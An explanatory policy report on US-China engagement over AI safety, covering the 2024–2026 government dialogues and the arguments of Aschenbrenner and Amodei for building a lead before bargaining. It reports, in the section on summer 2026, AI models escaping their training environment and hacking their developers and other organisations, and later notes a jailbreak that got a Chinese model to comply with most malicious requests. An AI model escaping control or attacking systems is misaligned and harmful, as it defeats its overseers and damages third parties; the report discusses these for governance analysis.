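# The case against engaging China on AI safety, and the replies to it

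## AI safety talks with China and the people who doubt them

The United States and China build nearly all of the world's most capable AI systems. Their governments compete over the technology for money and military advantage, but they also face some of the same dangers from it. A terrorist group could plan an attack with a Chinese model as easily as with an American one, and borders would not contain a system that escaped its developers' control. Some researchers, charities and former officials try to reduce these dangers through dialogue, joint research or agreements with Chinese experts, companies or officials. This report calls these efforts engagement work.

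Critics of AI safety talks with China, most of them American, think that safety depends on the United States and its allies staying ahead. Leopold Aschenbrenner, a former OpenAI researcher, argued in his 2024 essay series "Situational Awareness" that a safety treaty with China would not hold. Dario Amodei, who runs OpenAI's rival Anthropic, wants a coalition of democracies to build a lead first and bargain afterwards. National-security analysts and members of Congress have other objections. They are all arguing about a fairly small body of work.

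### What engagement work consists of

Diplomats classify these meetings by who takes part. Track I talks are between governments, and the officials involved can make commitments on behalf of their states. The first example for AI is the meeting of American and Chinese officials in Geneva in May 2024.

Track II talks bring together only private experts, such as academics, company scientists and retired generals. They can't make promises for their governments, so they speak more freely. The longest-running example on AI is the dialogue between the Brookings Institution, a Washington think tank, and Tsinghua University in Beijing, which began in 2019 and deals with AI in national security. Its early leaders were John Allen, a retired American general, and Fu Ying, a former Chinese vice foreign minister. The two groups have discussed cases such as an AI-enabled weapon striking an off-limits target.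 They also wrote a shared glossary of AI terms because they had found that they meant different things by the same words.

In Track 1.5 talks, serving officials meet with private experts, usually in an unofficial capacity. From 2009, the Center for Strategic and International Studies in Washington and the China Institutes of Contemporary International Relations in Beijing ran a series of such talks on cybersecurity. At the talks in 2011, State Department and Pentagon officials worked through simulated cyber crises with their Chinese counterparts, which neither government was then ready to do officially.

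The International Dialogues on AI Safety are also track II, but scientists dominate them, and they focus more on the loss of human control over AI than on its use in war. Western participants have included Yoshua Bengio, Geoffrey Hinton and Stuart Russell. Chinese participants have included Andrew Yao, the country's only winner of the Turing Award, computing's highest prize. The group first met in England in October 2023. In Beijing in March 2024, it agreed on a list of "red lines" that no AI system should cross. One barred systems from copying or improving themselves without explicit human approval. Others covered seeking power, helping to build weapons of mass destruction, carrying out serious cyberattacks and deceiving their own developers. The group later met in Venice and Shanghai.

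Other engagement work happens between meetings. Concordia AI, a social enterprise based in Beijing, publishes English-language surveys of Chinese safety research and policy, advises Chinese developers on managing risk, and brings foreign researchers to Chinese conferences. In 2025, Concordia and the Shanghai AI Laboratory, a state-backed research institute, published a framework for managing the risks of frontier models. Foreign readers who want to know what Chinese companies do about safety often start with Concordia's reports.

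Joint technical research is more limited, and mostly consists of papers with authors in both countries or agreed lists of problems worth studying. Researchers from American, Chinese and other institutions drew up one such list, the Singapore Consensus, in 2025. Supporters of joint research tend to favour topics that reveal little about how to build a stronger model, such as tests for dangerous behaviour or methods of verifying whether a party to an agreement is keeping it.

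Some of the same people advise governments. Bengio chairs the International AI Safety Report, a review of the science for policymakers. China is one of about thirty countries that named experts to the report's advisory panel. Participants in the unofficial track II talks say those talks helped prepare for official ones, but critics of track II dispute this.

### The government talks, 2024 to 2026

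President Joe Biden and President Xi Jinping agreed near San Francisco in November 2023 that their governments should talk about AI. Officials from the two countries met in Geneva on 14 May 2024. The meeting produced no joint statement, cooperation project or rules, according to *China Announces New U.S.-China AI Dialogue After Trump Visit*, an article in Geopolitechs, a newsletter on Chinese technology policy. The Americans raised China's misuse of AI, and the Chinese complained about export controls, the legal limits on selling advanced AI chips and chip-making machines to China.

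The two delegations also wanted different things from the meeting. The White House National Security Council and the State Department led the American side and treated the meeting as a specialised channel for managing risk. The Foreign Ministry's North America department led the Chinese side, with support from the technical ministries. Geopolitechs reads this as a sign that Beijing saw the talks mainly as another way to steady the whole relationship. China wanted the United Nations at the centre of AI governance, and the United States would not endorse that.

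No second meeting followed for about two years. The only notable result in that time came in Lima in November 2024, when Biden and Xi affirmed that humans, not AI, should control decisions to use nuclear weapons. After Donald Trump returned to office, his administration showed little interest in reviving the dialogue, and chips took up most of the attention.

This changed with Trump's state visit to Beijing on 13–15 May 2026 (Fudan University, 2026). Four days after the visit ended, a Chinese Foreign Ministry spokesperson announced that the two leaders had agreed on talks between their governments (Xinhua, *China, U.S. agree on intergovernmental dialogue on AI*, 2026). The US government made no formal announcement at the time, but Treasury Secretary Scott Bessent told CNBC that the two "A.I. superpowers" would set up a protocol on best practices to keep non-state actors from getting hold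 of powerful models. Trump was vaguer, telling Fox News that he wanted some guardrails but that it was hard to agree on them with a competitor.

Dylan Welch's *A Small Opening for Global AI Safety* (German Marshall Fund, 2026) lists the incidents that made AI safety a less hypothetical subject over the summer. In July a swarm of OpenAI's models broke out of their training environment and hacked OpenAI and Hugging Face, a platform for sharing models. Anthropic found that its own models had compromised three other organisations in the same month. Later cases involved Gemini, from Google, and Kimi-K3, from the Chinese company Moonshot, so neither country could treat the problem as only the other's.

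US and Chinese officials finally met in September, shortly before Xi's visit to Washington. Global Times' *China, US hold first dialogue on AI* (2026) reports that China's commerce ministry described the session as the first AI dialogue under the two countries' trade consultations. Economic officials meeting in New York discussed sharing information on AI risks and giving each other early warning of threats, according to Hürriyet Daily News' *US, China agree to open AI incident reporting channel*. Diplomats and security staff had run the Geneva meeting, but this time the officials who negotiate tariffs handled the subject.

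As the summit of 23–25 September closed, *Before the first AI crisis* (Kelly, Mishra and Murphy, 2026) reported that the presidents had finished without a formal AI agreement, although American officials had announced plans for an incident line before the leaders met. The White House issued a fact sheet that night, and the Chinese government followed with its own text on Saturday. *U.S. And China Vow Greater Cooperation On AI* (ChinaTechNews, 2026) quotes both. Each government said that there would be a standing dialogue on the risks and benefits of AI, with the next exchange in or by November, and a channel for communicating about AI incidents. The summit therefore did produce an agreement of a kind, through two parallel announcements, but neither limits what either country may build or deploy.

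The two texts use different names. The White House wrote of a "Super Intelligence (SI) Dialogue", using Trump's preferred term for AI. ABC News' *Is the world safer from AI risk after the Trump-Xi summit?* (2026) reports that the White House said both sides had agreed to adopt the term, but the Chinese version uses "AI" throughout. ABC News' *China and the US agree to set up a new AI safety channel* (2026) adds that the governments also promised faster work on communication between their militaries in a crisis.

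Bessent described some of the agenda at a gala in New York on 10 November. According to EconoTimes' *U.S. and China Plan AI Incident Channel for Advanced Models* (2026), the dialogue would cover how to assess advanced models before release and how to keep them under human oversight, and the channel would carry rapid warnings about serious incidents. A week later, EconoTimes' *U.S.-China AI Talks Are Due in November, but Alert Thresholds Remain Unclear* (2026) noted that public statements did not indicate who would staff the channel or what would happen after an alert.

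Trump and Xi met for about an hour in Shenzhen on 19 November, their third meeting that year. Trump publicly opposed global rules that might constrain AI, while Xi called for the two countries to coordinate on safety, according to EconoTimes' *Trump Rejects Global AI Rules as Xi Urges U.S.-China Safety Coordination* (2026). The next day, Bessent said the leaders had also agreed that a human should always be involved in military decisions that use AI, according to AsiaOne's *Trump, Xi agreed that military AI decisions should involve humans, Bessent says* (2026). This goes well beyond the Lima statement, which covered only nuclear weapons. It is hard to tell how far beyond, because Bessent spoke at one point of "any military decisions" and at another of major military operations, which would be a much narrower commitment.

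The next round of the AI dialogue had not yet taken place on 17 November, and the AsiaOne report of Bessent's interview three days later does not mention one. The presidents expect to meet again at the G20 summit in Miami in mid-December.

### Hawks and race advocates

People who oppose engagement, or are lukewarm about it, are often all called "hawks", but the label covers two separate positions. China hawks see China's government as an adversary to be constrained and distrust agreements with it. They would still hold this view if AI turned out to be a disappointment. Race advocates believe the United States must reach advanced AI first, which leaves open how it should treat China in other respects.

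Many people are both. Aschenbrenner wants the United States to win and regards the Chinese government as a menace to the free world. But Trump fits only one of the definitions. ABC News quotes him telling reporters in September, "Whoever wins with AI wins," and he has rejected calls to slow development. A thoroughgoing hawk would find much of his approach to China hard to accept. He has called Xi "my friend" and spoken of their "very special relationship" (Ng, 2026, *Trump, Xi signal closeness in Shenzhen even as trade, tech disputes linger*). His administration still lets China buy the H200, the American company Nvidia's second tier of AI chip, under licence, though it tightened other chip restrictions in the week of the Shenzhen meeting. Bessent said afterwards that the United States does not want to decouple from China economically.

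People can also be hawkish on China and oppose the race to build superintelligence. Steve Bannon, Trump's former chief strategist, has for years been one of the loudest American critics of the Chinese Communist Party. In October 2025 he signed a public statement calling for a ban on developing superintelligence, at least until scientists broadly agree that it can be done safely and the public supports it.

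Neither label determines what a person thinks about talks. Bessent wants American laboratories to keep their lead and is also the public face of the dialogue with Beijing. *Renewed US-China AI dialogue serves US security interests* (Chow, 2026) reports that some former American officials support the talks for a reason a hawk could share, which is that they think the meetings give Washington a look at China's advances and weak points. Opposing engagement therefore also requires an argument about the effects of talks.

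### Three objections

**Talks are futile.** Critics point to the record of past talks, which they say achieved nothing. Stan (2026), published a few days before the Washington summit, is headlined *The last Trump-Xi AI talks produced nothing. Round two*. Even Welch, who favours talking, wrote for the German Marshall Fund that recent engagement had "yielded little other than frustration". Critics blame the two countries' incentives. Sarah Kreps, who directs the Tech Policy Institute at Cornell University, told ABC News that both countries want to avoid a catastrophe but also value AI for global competition, which makes strong joint action very difficult. Critics add that a signed treaty would not solve this if neither side could check the other's compliance. Each would have to fear a breakout, in which the other leaves the agreement or cheats on it to gain a decisive advantage before anyone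 can respond.

One objection to talks is that they help China. Joint research could pass on know-how that makes Chinese models stronger as well as safer, and friendly meetings could make it harder to keep up pressure over chips. Summits also raise China's standing. Analysts cited in AsiaOne's *As Trump basks in summit pomp, China's Xi strengthens his hand* (2026) judged that Trump had gained little from his three meetings with Xi in 2026, while Xi had strengthened his position in the world. Another objection is that talks slow only the United States. Courts, journalists and their own employees would hold American companies to an agreed limit, but Chinese companies might not keep to it. Some supporters of restraint share this worry. When Amodei announced a precautionary slowdown in September 2026, he warned that Chinese companies might eventually pull ahead.

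**Talks are premature.** People who hold this view accept that the United States will have to negotiate with China at some point, but they think it is too early. Their argument depends on the capability lead, which is how many months one country's best models are ahead of the other's. They argue that with a short lead, the United States has little to offer and can't risk pausing while it bargains. With a longer lead, it could ask for more and wait out a refusal. They therefore advise widening the gap first, mainly through export controls, and opening serious negotiations when China has more reason to accept American terms. Bessent used part of this reasoning in May 2026, when he linked the new talks to China being "substantially behind", but he thought the lead was already long enough to start.

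## Leopold Aschenbrenner's argument that a safety treaty with China would not hold

Leopold Aschenbrenner worked on OpenAI's Superalignment team, which studied how people could control AI systems smarter than themselves, until the company fired him in April 2024. Two months later he published the essay series "Situational Awareness", and he then founded an AI investment fund with the same name, according to a course page from Aalborg University. In the series he predicts that AI will match people at most mental work by about 2027. He expects superintelligence, meaning AI far more capable than any human, to follow within a few years.

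In the chapter *The Free World Must Prevail*, Aschenbrenner calls the hope of an international safety treaty "fanciful". He argues that even if Chinese leaders understood the dangers, they would also see how much they could gain by cheating.

### Why he thinks an early treaty would fail

The argument has five steps:

1. Superintelligence gives whoever has it a decisive military advantage. Aschenbrenner compares this with the 1991 Gulf War, when a coalition with technology 20 to 30 years ahead of Iraq's won the ground war in 100 hours. Billions of automated scientists could produce a lead like that in a few years. He thinks it would overcome even nuclear weapons, because better sensors could find submarines and tiny drones could sabotage missiles before launch.
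2. China can compete. By 2024 it could make chips of the generation that Nvidia used for its A100, and in a decade it had added about as much electricity capacity as the United States has in total. It could steal what it lacked. Aschenbrenner thought security at American laboratories was so weak that spies could take both the key research ideas and the weights, the numbers that make up a trained model.
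3. A government that grasps the danger also grasps the prize. Officials who take AI seriously enough to fear it will realise that falling a few months behind could mean staying behind for good.
4. An early treaty is therefore unstable, because breakout is too tempting. Either side could secretly start an intelligence explosion, in which AI systems do AI research and each generation speeds up the next. Each would also fear that the other had already begun.
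5. Safety therefore needs a healthy lead for the United States and its allies. With a lead of two months, Americans could not afford to slow down. With two years, they could pause for six months at a critical point to check that their systems were under control.

Aschenbrenner supports the claim about breakout with a Cold War comparison. In the 1980s the United States and the Soviet Union agreed to deep cuts in their nuclear arsenals, but each kept thousands of weapons, so a cheater who built some more would have gained little. If both had disarmed completely, a few secret bombs would have given a cheater a decisive advantage. He thinks an AI treaty would be like complete disarmament, because a few months of secret work could be decisive. The Lowy Institute's *Nuclear fallacy* similarly warns that each side might launch a system it knew to be unsafe to stop the other from launching first.

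### The deal he would offer later

Aschenbrenner does want an agreement with China, but only once it is clear that the United States will win. He argues that Chinese leaders would then know they could not catch up and would have to negotiate. The United States would promise not to interfere in China's affairs and would share the peaceful benefits of superintelligence.

He describes the other half of the bargain in *The Project*, the chapter in which he predicts a government-led American AI programme by 2027 or 2028. Countries that accepted the offer would give up their own superintelligence projects, make safety commitments and restrict AI applications with military uses. His models include the Non-Proliferation Treaty, under which most countries forgo nuclear weapons and get help with civilian nuclear technology.

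This would require a lot of trust from China. A country with complete military dominance could break a promise of non-interference whenever it liked, and Aschenbrenner doesn't explain how China could enforce one. He also assumes that the winner would care about safety. In *Superintelligence and the Triple Risk of an AI Race*, Rendall, Hellrigel-Holderbaum and Dung (2026) doubt that the Trump administration would. They say it has sought dominance in AI while showing little concern about whether superintelligence would do what people want. They add that an American monopoly could help a would-be dictator at home.

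Aschenbrenner partly anticipates these worries. He admits that competing American companies might not use their lead to work on safety, which is one reason he wants the government in charge. He could also say that a lead gives the United States the option to slow down, whereas a close race does not. That is true, but his plan would then depend on who is in the White House at the time.

### A worked example of breakout

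The claim about breakout depends on how large a lead would be decisive and how long the other side would take to detect and answer cheating. To illustrate with assumed numbers, suppose that the United States and China have equally good AI and agree to stop improving it, and that a six-month lead would be decisive. One of them cheats. The other takes five months to detect the secret project and four more to answer it, either by disabling the project or by restarting its own research at the same pace. By then the cheater is nine months ahead, three more than it needed.

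The table changes one or two assumptions at a time. "Speed" compares the secret project with normal progress before the agreement.

| Assumed case | Months to detect | Months to answer | Speed | Lead gained | Decisive? |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Starting case | 5 | 4 | 1 | 9 months | Yes |
| Closer monitoring | 1 | 4 | 1 | 5 months | No |
| Tight limits on computing power | 5 | 4 | 1/3 | 3 months | No |
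| Closer monitoring during an intelligence explosion | 1 | 4 | 3 | 15 months | Yes |

In general, cheating fails if

(months to detect + months to answer) × speed < decisive lead.

The last row shows the situation that worries Aschenbrenner. Once AI is speeding up its own research, even a month's delay in catching a cheater gives the cheater a large lead. But the formula suggests that governments would do better to sign a treaty before that point, while progress is slower and they have more time to react.

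A lead at the start also changes the result. Suppose the United States were four months ahead when both sides stopped. It would need only two more months for a decisive lead, while China would need ten. Under closer monitoring, a cheater would gain five months, which would be enough for the United States but not for China. An American lead therefore makes an agreement safer for the United States and riskier for China. This is a problem for Aschenbrenner's plan, because he wants to make his offer when the gap is widest.

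Some recent proposals try to change these numbers. *AI 2027's author returns with a plan to change the ending* sets out the main features of "Plan A", a proposal by Daniel Kokotajlo, another former OpenAI researcher. The activity of data centres that train the most advanced models would be made public, so that others could detect cheating sooner. If the deal collapsed, each side could respond faster by destroying the computing capacity that the other had added since signing. The plan also aims to give several countries similar capabilities, so that no country starts far ahead.

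Scher, Abecassis and colleagues at the Machine Intelligence Research Institute (2025) propose in *An International Agreement to Prevent the Premature Creation of Artificial Superintelligence* that the United States and China lead a coalition that restricts large training runs and dangerous research. These restrictions would slow a secret project. Both plans rely on verification that nobody has yet tried on this scale.

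### Whether a few months would be decisive

If a six-month lead were not decisive, cheating would be less tempting and a treaty would be easier to keep. Rendall and colleagues report that the political scientist James Fearon doubts superintelligence would defeat nuclear deterrence. He argues that countries could protect their weapons with countermeasures that even a superintelligent opponent would struggle to overcome. Others think that spying would soon wipe out any lead.

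Aschenbrenner could reply that the fear of a decisive advantage is enough to make a treaty break down. Rendall and colleagues accept part of this, since they think even a groundless fear of a first strike could make states quicker to shoot in a crisis. But Aschenbrenner's own plan requires the advantage to be real, because the United States could not otherwise dictate terms to a nuclear-armed China.

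### Whether China is racing

Seán Ó hÉigeartaigh, who studies AI governance at Cambridge, has made the best-known case that China is not racing to build superintelligence. In "The Most Dangerous Fiction", which Rendall and colleagues quote, he concludes that the story of a Chinese race is "almost entirely constructed and promoted by US-associated actors". He and Kristy Loke wrote in The Wire China in 2025 that most of China's influential policy advisers did not expect AGI (AI that matches people at most mental tasks) to arrive soon. They found no sign of a Chinese Manhattan Project to build it. In their view, the race to AGI is between American companies.

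Kyle Chan of the Brookings Institution gave a similar account to a House committee in April 2026. In *Competing AI strategies for the US and China* (2026), he testified that Chinese policymakers want to spread AI through factories, hospitals and government services, and that AGI is not their goal. Chinese companies focus on cheaper, more efficient models and on robots. Alibaba planned to invest about $53 billion in AI over three years, while four American companies planned to spend $650 billion in 2026 alone.

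Chan also says that Chinese companies focus on efficiency partly because they lack chips and capital. It is therefore hard to tell whether they would have the same priorities if they had more of both.

Chan's evidence mostly supports Aschenbrenner's view of China's capabilities. In four years, China has added as much generating capacity as the entire American grid has, and it is running what Chan calls a "Manhattan Project-like" programme to make its own chips. DeepSeek and Alibaba talk about reaching AGI. American companies have accused Chinese laboratories of large-scale distillation, which means training a model on a stronger model's outputs. But Chan thinks distillation explains only part of China's progress and that Chinese researchers have made real advances of their own.

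Aschenbrenner wrote about what would happen "if and when" the Communist Party woke up to AGI. He advised Americans to assume that it would, but never claimed that Beijing was already racing. The evidence up to the spring of 2026 suggests that the Party had not yet woken up to AGI, at least in public. This weakens the case for American haste, but it does less to support a treaty, because a treaty would have to hold even if Beijing changed its mind.

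### Whether the warning creates the race

American warnings like Aschenbrenner's might lead China to take AI more seriously. The writer Richard Hanania raised this worry soon after "Situational Awareness" appeared, arguing that Americans should not want to draw Beijing's attention to AI, whether it turned out to be hard or easy to control. If it was hard, the United States would be better off if it could slow down alone, without having to bargain with a rival, and if it was easy, a China that ignored AI would still be less of a threat.

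Hanania thinks governments often copy their peers instead of working out for themselves what would make them powerful. His main example is genetics. Chinese authorities imprisoned He Jiankui, who made the first gene-edited babies, after an outcry among Western ethicists, though some Americans had expected China to rush into engineering smarter children. Hanania suspects that China would have been keener on genetic enhancement if Western governments had spent twenty years calling it a matter of national security.

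On Dwarkesh Patel's podcast, Aschenbrenner conceded that publishing his essay involved a difficult trade-off and said he hoped more Americans than Chinese would read it. Hanania replied that the problem was the American readers, because if they persuaded Washington to treat AI as a weapon, Beijing would follow its example even if no one there had read the essay.

The essay found readers close to power, including Ivanka Trump, who shared it in September 2024. Two months later, a commission that advises Congress on China recommended a "Manhattan Project-like program" to reach AGI. Lawfare pointed out in 2024 that such a programme would also suit people with money in AI, including Aschenbrenner, who was raising his fund on the same thesis. His financial interest is a reason to check his premises carefully, though it does not make them false.

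His best defence is that the race story predates his writing on AI. Transformer's *How Silicon Valley sold Washington an AI race* traces American fears of losing to China to 2017, when Beijing published a plan to become a world leader in AI by 2030. He can also say that Chinese officials would have noticed the technology's progress without his help. Hanania's advice to keep quiet made most sense if superintelligence was only two or three years away and China might not notice in that time. It is of little use now that the White House has announced a "Super Intelligence Dialogue" with Beijing.

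However, American policy has already prompted one Chinese crash programme. Chan testified that export controls shocked China's leaders into making self-sufficiency in chips a priority. This makes Hanania's worry harder to dismiss, though it doesn't prove that an American superintelligence project would have the same effect.

### Whether both governments fear losing control

Mark Brakel, policy director of the Future of Life Institute, which campaigns for limits on AI, argues in *Panda vs. Eagle* (2024) that China has its own reasons to hold back. He says racing makes sense only if someone can win, and nobody wins if the AI escapes human control. He points to senior Chinese figures who have warned of this, such as Andrew Yao and Xue Lan, who heads the state's expert committee on AI governance. Xi praised Yao's work in a letter in June 2024 and brought up AI risk at a Central Committee meeting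 the next month. Brakel acknowledges that others in China, including the science minister at the time, opposed restraint.

Aschenbrenner thinks this fear would not be enough to make a treaty hold, because the same officials would also see what they could gain from advanced AI. The Washington summit of September 2026 fits this view because it set no limits on what either country could build, even after that summer's AI escapes.

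Katzke and Futerman question whether the prize would look so attractive. In *The Manhattan Trap* (2024), they start from Aschenbrenner's assumption that superintelligence could defeat a superpower's armed forces. If so, a system that escaped control could also defeat the country that built it. They conclude that the two governments face a trust dilemma, in which each would rather that both held back, and races only if it expects the other to. In a prisoner's dilemma, by contrast, each side gains by cheating whatever the other does.

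This makes an agreement more attractive, but not necessarily more stable. Aschenbrenner says that a treaty could break because one side wants to cheat or because it fears that the other will, and in a trust dilemma that fear is enough. Much depends on how likely leaders think they are to lose control of superintelligence. Aschenbrenner admits that nobody yet knows how to control it reliably, but he expects researchers to solve the problem if they have enough time. A leader who shares his optimism will be tempted to cheat, while one who thinks that the winner would probably lose control has much less to gain from cheating.

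### Whether a crash programme invites sabotage

Some critics of a crash programme are as worried about American security as Aschenbrenner is. In *Superintelligence Strategy* (2025), the safety researcher Dan Hendrycks, former Google chief executive Eric Schmidt and Scale AI founder Alexandr Wang argue that if one country made a bid for dominance through AI, they would expect a rival to sabotage the project. They call this situation Mutual Assured AI Malfunction. Delaney explains in *Crucial Considerations in ASI Deterrence* that the attacks could range from hacking data centres to bombing them or their power supply. Hendrycks calls an American "AI Manhattan Project" ill-advised in *On the Rationality of Deterring ASI*, his summary of the strategy.

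Katzke and Futerman list three ways a country might race without serious risk of attack. Its rivals might not understand what superintelligence means, the project might stay secret, or the rivals might think they could still win. Aschenbrenner assumes that China will understand, and no one could easily hide a project of the size he describes. A clear American lead would remove China's hope of winning. The United States would therefore be offering the deal he proposes when China had the most reason to attack.

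Aschenbrenner saw the danger of a last-ditch Chinese attack. He wants the government to defend the data centres, and he says that one purpose of the deal is to prevent such an attack. He could also argue that China would not dare to strike. Rendall and colleagues find it hard to imagine either country going to war with a nuclear-armed rival over research that looks harmless, though they think this could change if an intelligence explosion were plainly under way.

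But if fear of war would stop China from attacking an American project, it might also stop the United States from attacking a Chinese one that broke a treaty. If sabotage does work, the threat of it makes a crash programme dangerous, but it also makes a treaty easier to enforce, because both countries could respond quickly to cheating. In the worked example, cutting the response time from four months to less than one would be enough to make the agreement hold, even if detecting a secret project still took five months.

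## Dario Amodei's argument for building a lead before bargaining

Dario Amodei, the chief executive of Anthropic, shares some of Aschenbrenner's premises. He expects AI to become a "country of geniuses in a datacenter", and he wants the United States and its allies to build it before China does. But he says less than Aschenbrenner about why treaties break down, and more about time. He thinks a country with a comfortable lead has time to be careful and can offer its rivals terms. He does not ask Americans in any of his essays to stop talking to China in the meantime.

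### From the entente to the coalition

Amodei set out the entente strategy in *Machines of Loving Grace* (October 2024), an essay mostly about the good AI could do. He took the strategy's name from a forthcoming paper by RAND, an American research organisation. A coalition of democracies would secure the supply chain for advanced AI and keep chips and chip-making machines from its adversaries. It would then have military superiority as a stick and, as a carrot, a share in AI's benefits for countries that supported its strategy of promoting democracy. As more countries joined, the holdouts would become isolated, until they too would be better off giving up the competition. He hoped for an "eternal 1991", in which democracies kept the upper hand they had when the Soviet Union collapsed.

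In January 2025 the Chinese company DeepSeek released a model that rivalled American ones at lower cost, and some commentators concluded that export controls had failed. In *On DeepSeek and Export Controls*, Amodei argued that the controls now mattered more. He expected AI smarter than almost all people at almost everything to arrive in 2026 or 2027 and to require millions of chips. If China could get that many, the world would be bipolar, and he doubted that the balance would last because China could direct more of its talent and capital to military uses. Otherwise the world would be unipolar, at least for a while, and the leading side might use its AI to build better AI and make its lead permanent. He adds in a footnote that the aim is to prevent Chinese military dominance, and that everyone should enjoy AI's benefits in science and medicine.

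Jordan Schneider asked Amodei about cooperation the next month, in an interview for the newsletter ChinaTalk. Amodei was "relatively skeptical" but thought "we should try". As he understood it, Chinese officials had shown little interest when an American delegation raised AI safety. He said treaties or shared goals might still make things 10% safer, which would be worth having. He thought only very strong evidence of a danger to every country would achieve more, and he told people who wanted a pause that producing that evidence should be their first task.

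A year later, in *The Adolescence of Technology* (January 2026), Amodei called the idea of stopping AI, or even slowing it substantially, "fundamentally untenable". He argued that authoritarian countries would carry on even if every company in the democracies stopped, and he saw no way to enforce a deal with them. He made a possible exception for biological weapons, since even dictatorships do not want massive bioterrorist attacks.

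In *2028*, a policy paper published in May 2026, Anthropic supports safety dialogue with Chinese experts but thinks it is most likely to succeed when the United States has a large advantage. A month later, Amodei's *Policy on the AI Exponential* set out more detailed rules for the coalition. Members would share chips, coordinate safety standards and defend one another. Countries less committed to democracy could join if they met the coalition's standards, and ideally the whole world would join.

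Amodei therefore accepts some engagement work now, for modest gains, and wants to leave the main bargain until the United States is stronger.

He also has money at stake. Anthropic competes with Chinese companies, so controls that slow them down help its sales, and a ban on copying American models would too. But Amodei also supports mandatory safety tests that would bind Anthropic, and he lists AI companies among the groups that might misuse AI to seize power. Nvidia has the opposite commercial interest and argues for selling more chips to China. Anthropic's estimates are best compared with those of people who sell neither models nor chips.

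### What a lead would buy

Amodei gave Schneider the same example that Aschenbrenner uses, a two-year lead of which six months go on safety. That leaves 18 months.

In May 2026 Anthropic said the actual lead was "at least several months" and might reach 12 to 24 months with the right policies. If "several" means six, the same half-year of safety work would use up the whole lead.

Distillation could make this worse. Suppose Chinese companies can use American models' outputs to make nine months of ordinary progress in six months. The table shows where the two countries would stand after a six-month American pause.

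| US lead before the pause | China at ordinary speed | China at 1.5 times ordinary speed |
|---|---|---|
| 24 months | US 18 months ahead | US 15 months ahead |
| 12 months | US 6 months ahead | US 3 months ahead |
| 6 months | Level | US 2 months behind |

In the last case, Chinese companies catch up after four months. They then have no stronger American model to copy, so they return to ordinary speed for the remaining two months. American companies could limit the loss by keeping their best models private. But a faster China would also shorten the lead before any pause begins, by six months every year at 1.5 times ordinary speed.

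Amodei thinks denying China chips can slow it for a few years at most, because after that it will make its own. He told Schneider that China would probably catch up in chipmaking within 10 to 15 years, but that the critical period for AI would come by 2030 at the latest. If powerful AI takes much longer than he expects, the lead from export controls may be gone by the time anyone needs it. He would still refuse to sell the chips, because he thinks China will build its own industry either way and sales only help it in the meantime.

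### The gap in chips and the gap in models

Chips are the strongest part of Amodei's case. Anthropic cites an analysis which found that Huawei, China's leading designer of AI chips, would produce 4% as much computing power as Nvidia in 2026 and 2% in 2027. McGuire's *China's AI Chip Deficit*, a study for the Council on Foreign Relations, gives the same figures. They assume that Huawei makes two million AI chips in 2026 and four million in 2027, twice McGuire's central estimate. On the central estimate, Huawei would produce less than 3% as much computing power as Nvidia in 2026 and 1% in 2027.

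A newer estimate is close to these. *How far behind Nvidia is Huawei?* (Somala and Bye, 2026) puts Nvidia's output at roughly 25 times Huawei's. It summarises a longer study by the research group Epoch AI, which expects Huawei to make 1.5 million chips in 2026 and Nvidia 5.9 million. Huawei's chips are also much weaker. Measured in units of Nvidia's older H100 chip, the totals are 880,000 and 23 million, so Huawei's output is just under 4% of Nvidia's, or 6% at most.

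Huawei is mainly short of high-bandwidth memory, the fast memory that sits beside the processor. It has relied on a foreign stockpile that Epoch AI expects to run out in 2026. If Huawei has only Chinese-made memory, its output could stay around 1% of Nvidia's through 2028.

SemiAnalysis' *Huawei Ascend Production Ramp* seems more optimistic about China. It estimates that the chipmaker SMIC could produce tens of millions of processor dies a year for Huawei if it devoted all its advanced capacity to them. But a die is only the computing part of an AI chip, and Huawei would still need the memory.

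Besides using Huawei's chips, Chinese companies can rent American chips in other countries, because US export law covers the sale of chips but not remote access to them. According to ServerNews' *Китай обходит санкции США через облака* (2026), a Russian report that cites the South China Morning Post, foreign cloud services give China the equivalent of about 1 million H100s in 2026, which will rise to 2.8 million by the end of 2027. The 2026 figure is larger than Huawei's total output that year. Licensed sales of Nvidia's H200 add to this. McGuire calculates that three million H200s in one year would give China more computing power than it could make for itself until 2028 or 2029.

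The largest data centres show a similar gap. Cottier and Bye (2026), in *What Huawei's Horinger data center reveals about China's compute gap*, used satellite images to study a Huawei site in Inner Mongolia, one of the biggest in China. It has roughly 7% of the computing capacity of the world's largest, Colossus 2 in Tennessee, and they expect it to stay far behind until at least 2028. China is much closer in total data-centre capacity. Everlyn, Patel and Schaabi (2026), in *The Chinese AI Infrastructure Boom*, count over 24 gigawatts in China and 56 in the United States. These totals include ordinary computing as well as AI, so they are a poor guide to who can train the best model.

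The gap between the models is much smaller than the gap in chips. In January 2025 Amodei judged that DeepSeek had nearly matched American models 7 to 10 months older. Sixteen months later Anthropic estimated the gap at "at least several months". *US vs China*, a website that compiles statistics on the competition, quotes Stanford's AI Index for 2026, which put the best American and Chinese models 2.7 percentage points apart. In early 2023 the difference was between 17.5 and 31.6 points. Both measures are rough, and percentage points do not convert into months, but neither suggests that the United States has pulled away since it first restricted AI chip sales in October 2022.

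### What distillation explains

Anthropic blames two loopholes. One is access to American chips through smuggling and overseas data centres. Prosecutors have charged a co-founder of the server maker Supermicro and two others with diverting $2.5 billion worth of servers to China. The other is distillation. Anthropic says Chinese laboratories have opened thousands of fraudulent accounts to collect American models' answers and train on them. It thinks closing both could produce the 12-to-24-month lead.

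In *On DeepSeek and Export Controls*, written in early 2025, Amodei took no position on whether DeepSeek had distilled American models, and he credited its engineers with real innovations. The 2026 paper also acknowledges Chinese talent but gives copying a much larger role. Chan's view that distillation explains only part of China's progress is closer to Amodei's earlier view.

Neither Anthropic nor Chan says how many months of progress China has gained from distillation, and the plan depends heavily on that number. If it is large, stopping distillation would widen the lead quickly. If Chinese companies have kept up mainly through their own engineering, they will probably continue to do so. Anthropic replies that good engineering also needs chips, because researchers find better methods by running experiments. Chinese developers do complain of a chip shortage, and McGuire notes that DeepSeek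 has repeatedly named computing power as its biggest constraint.

### Safety testing at Chinese laboratories

Anthropic also argues that American leadership is safer because Chinese laboratories take fewer precautions. As of 2025, only 3 of 13 leading Chinese laboratories had published any safety evaluation results, and none had published tests of whether their models help with chemical, biological, radiological or nuclear weapons. When a US government testing centre used a common jailbreak (wording meant to get past a model's safeguards), DeepSeek's R1-0528 complied with 94% of plainly malicious requests, compared with 8% for American reference models.

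These figures are getting old, and the first counts only what laboratories published, which may be less than they tested. But newer evidence supports the same conclusion. An assessment from April 2026 found that Moonshot's Kimi K2.5 failed to refuse requests related to such weapons far more often than leading American models did. Chinese laboratories also often release their models' weights, and anyone who downloads the weights can remove the safeguards.

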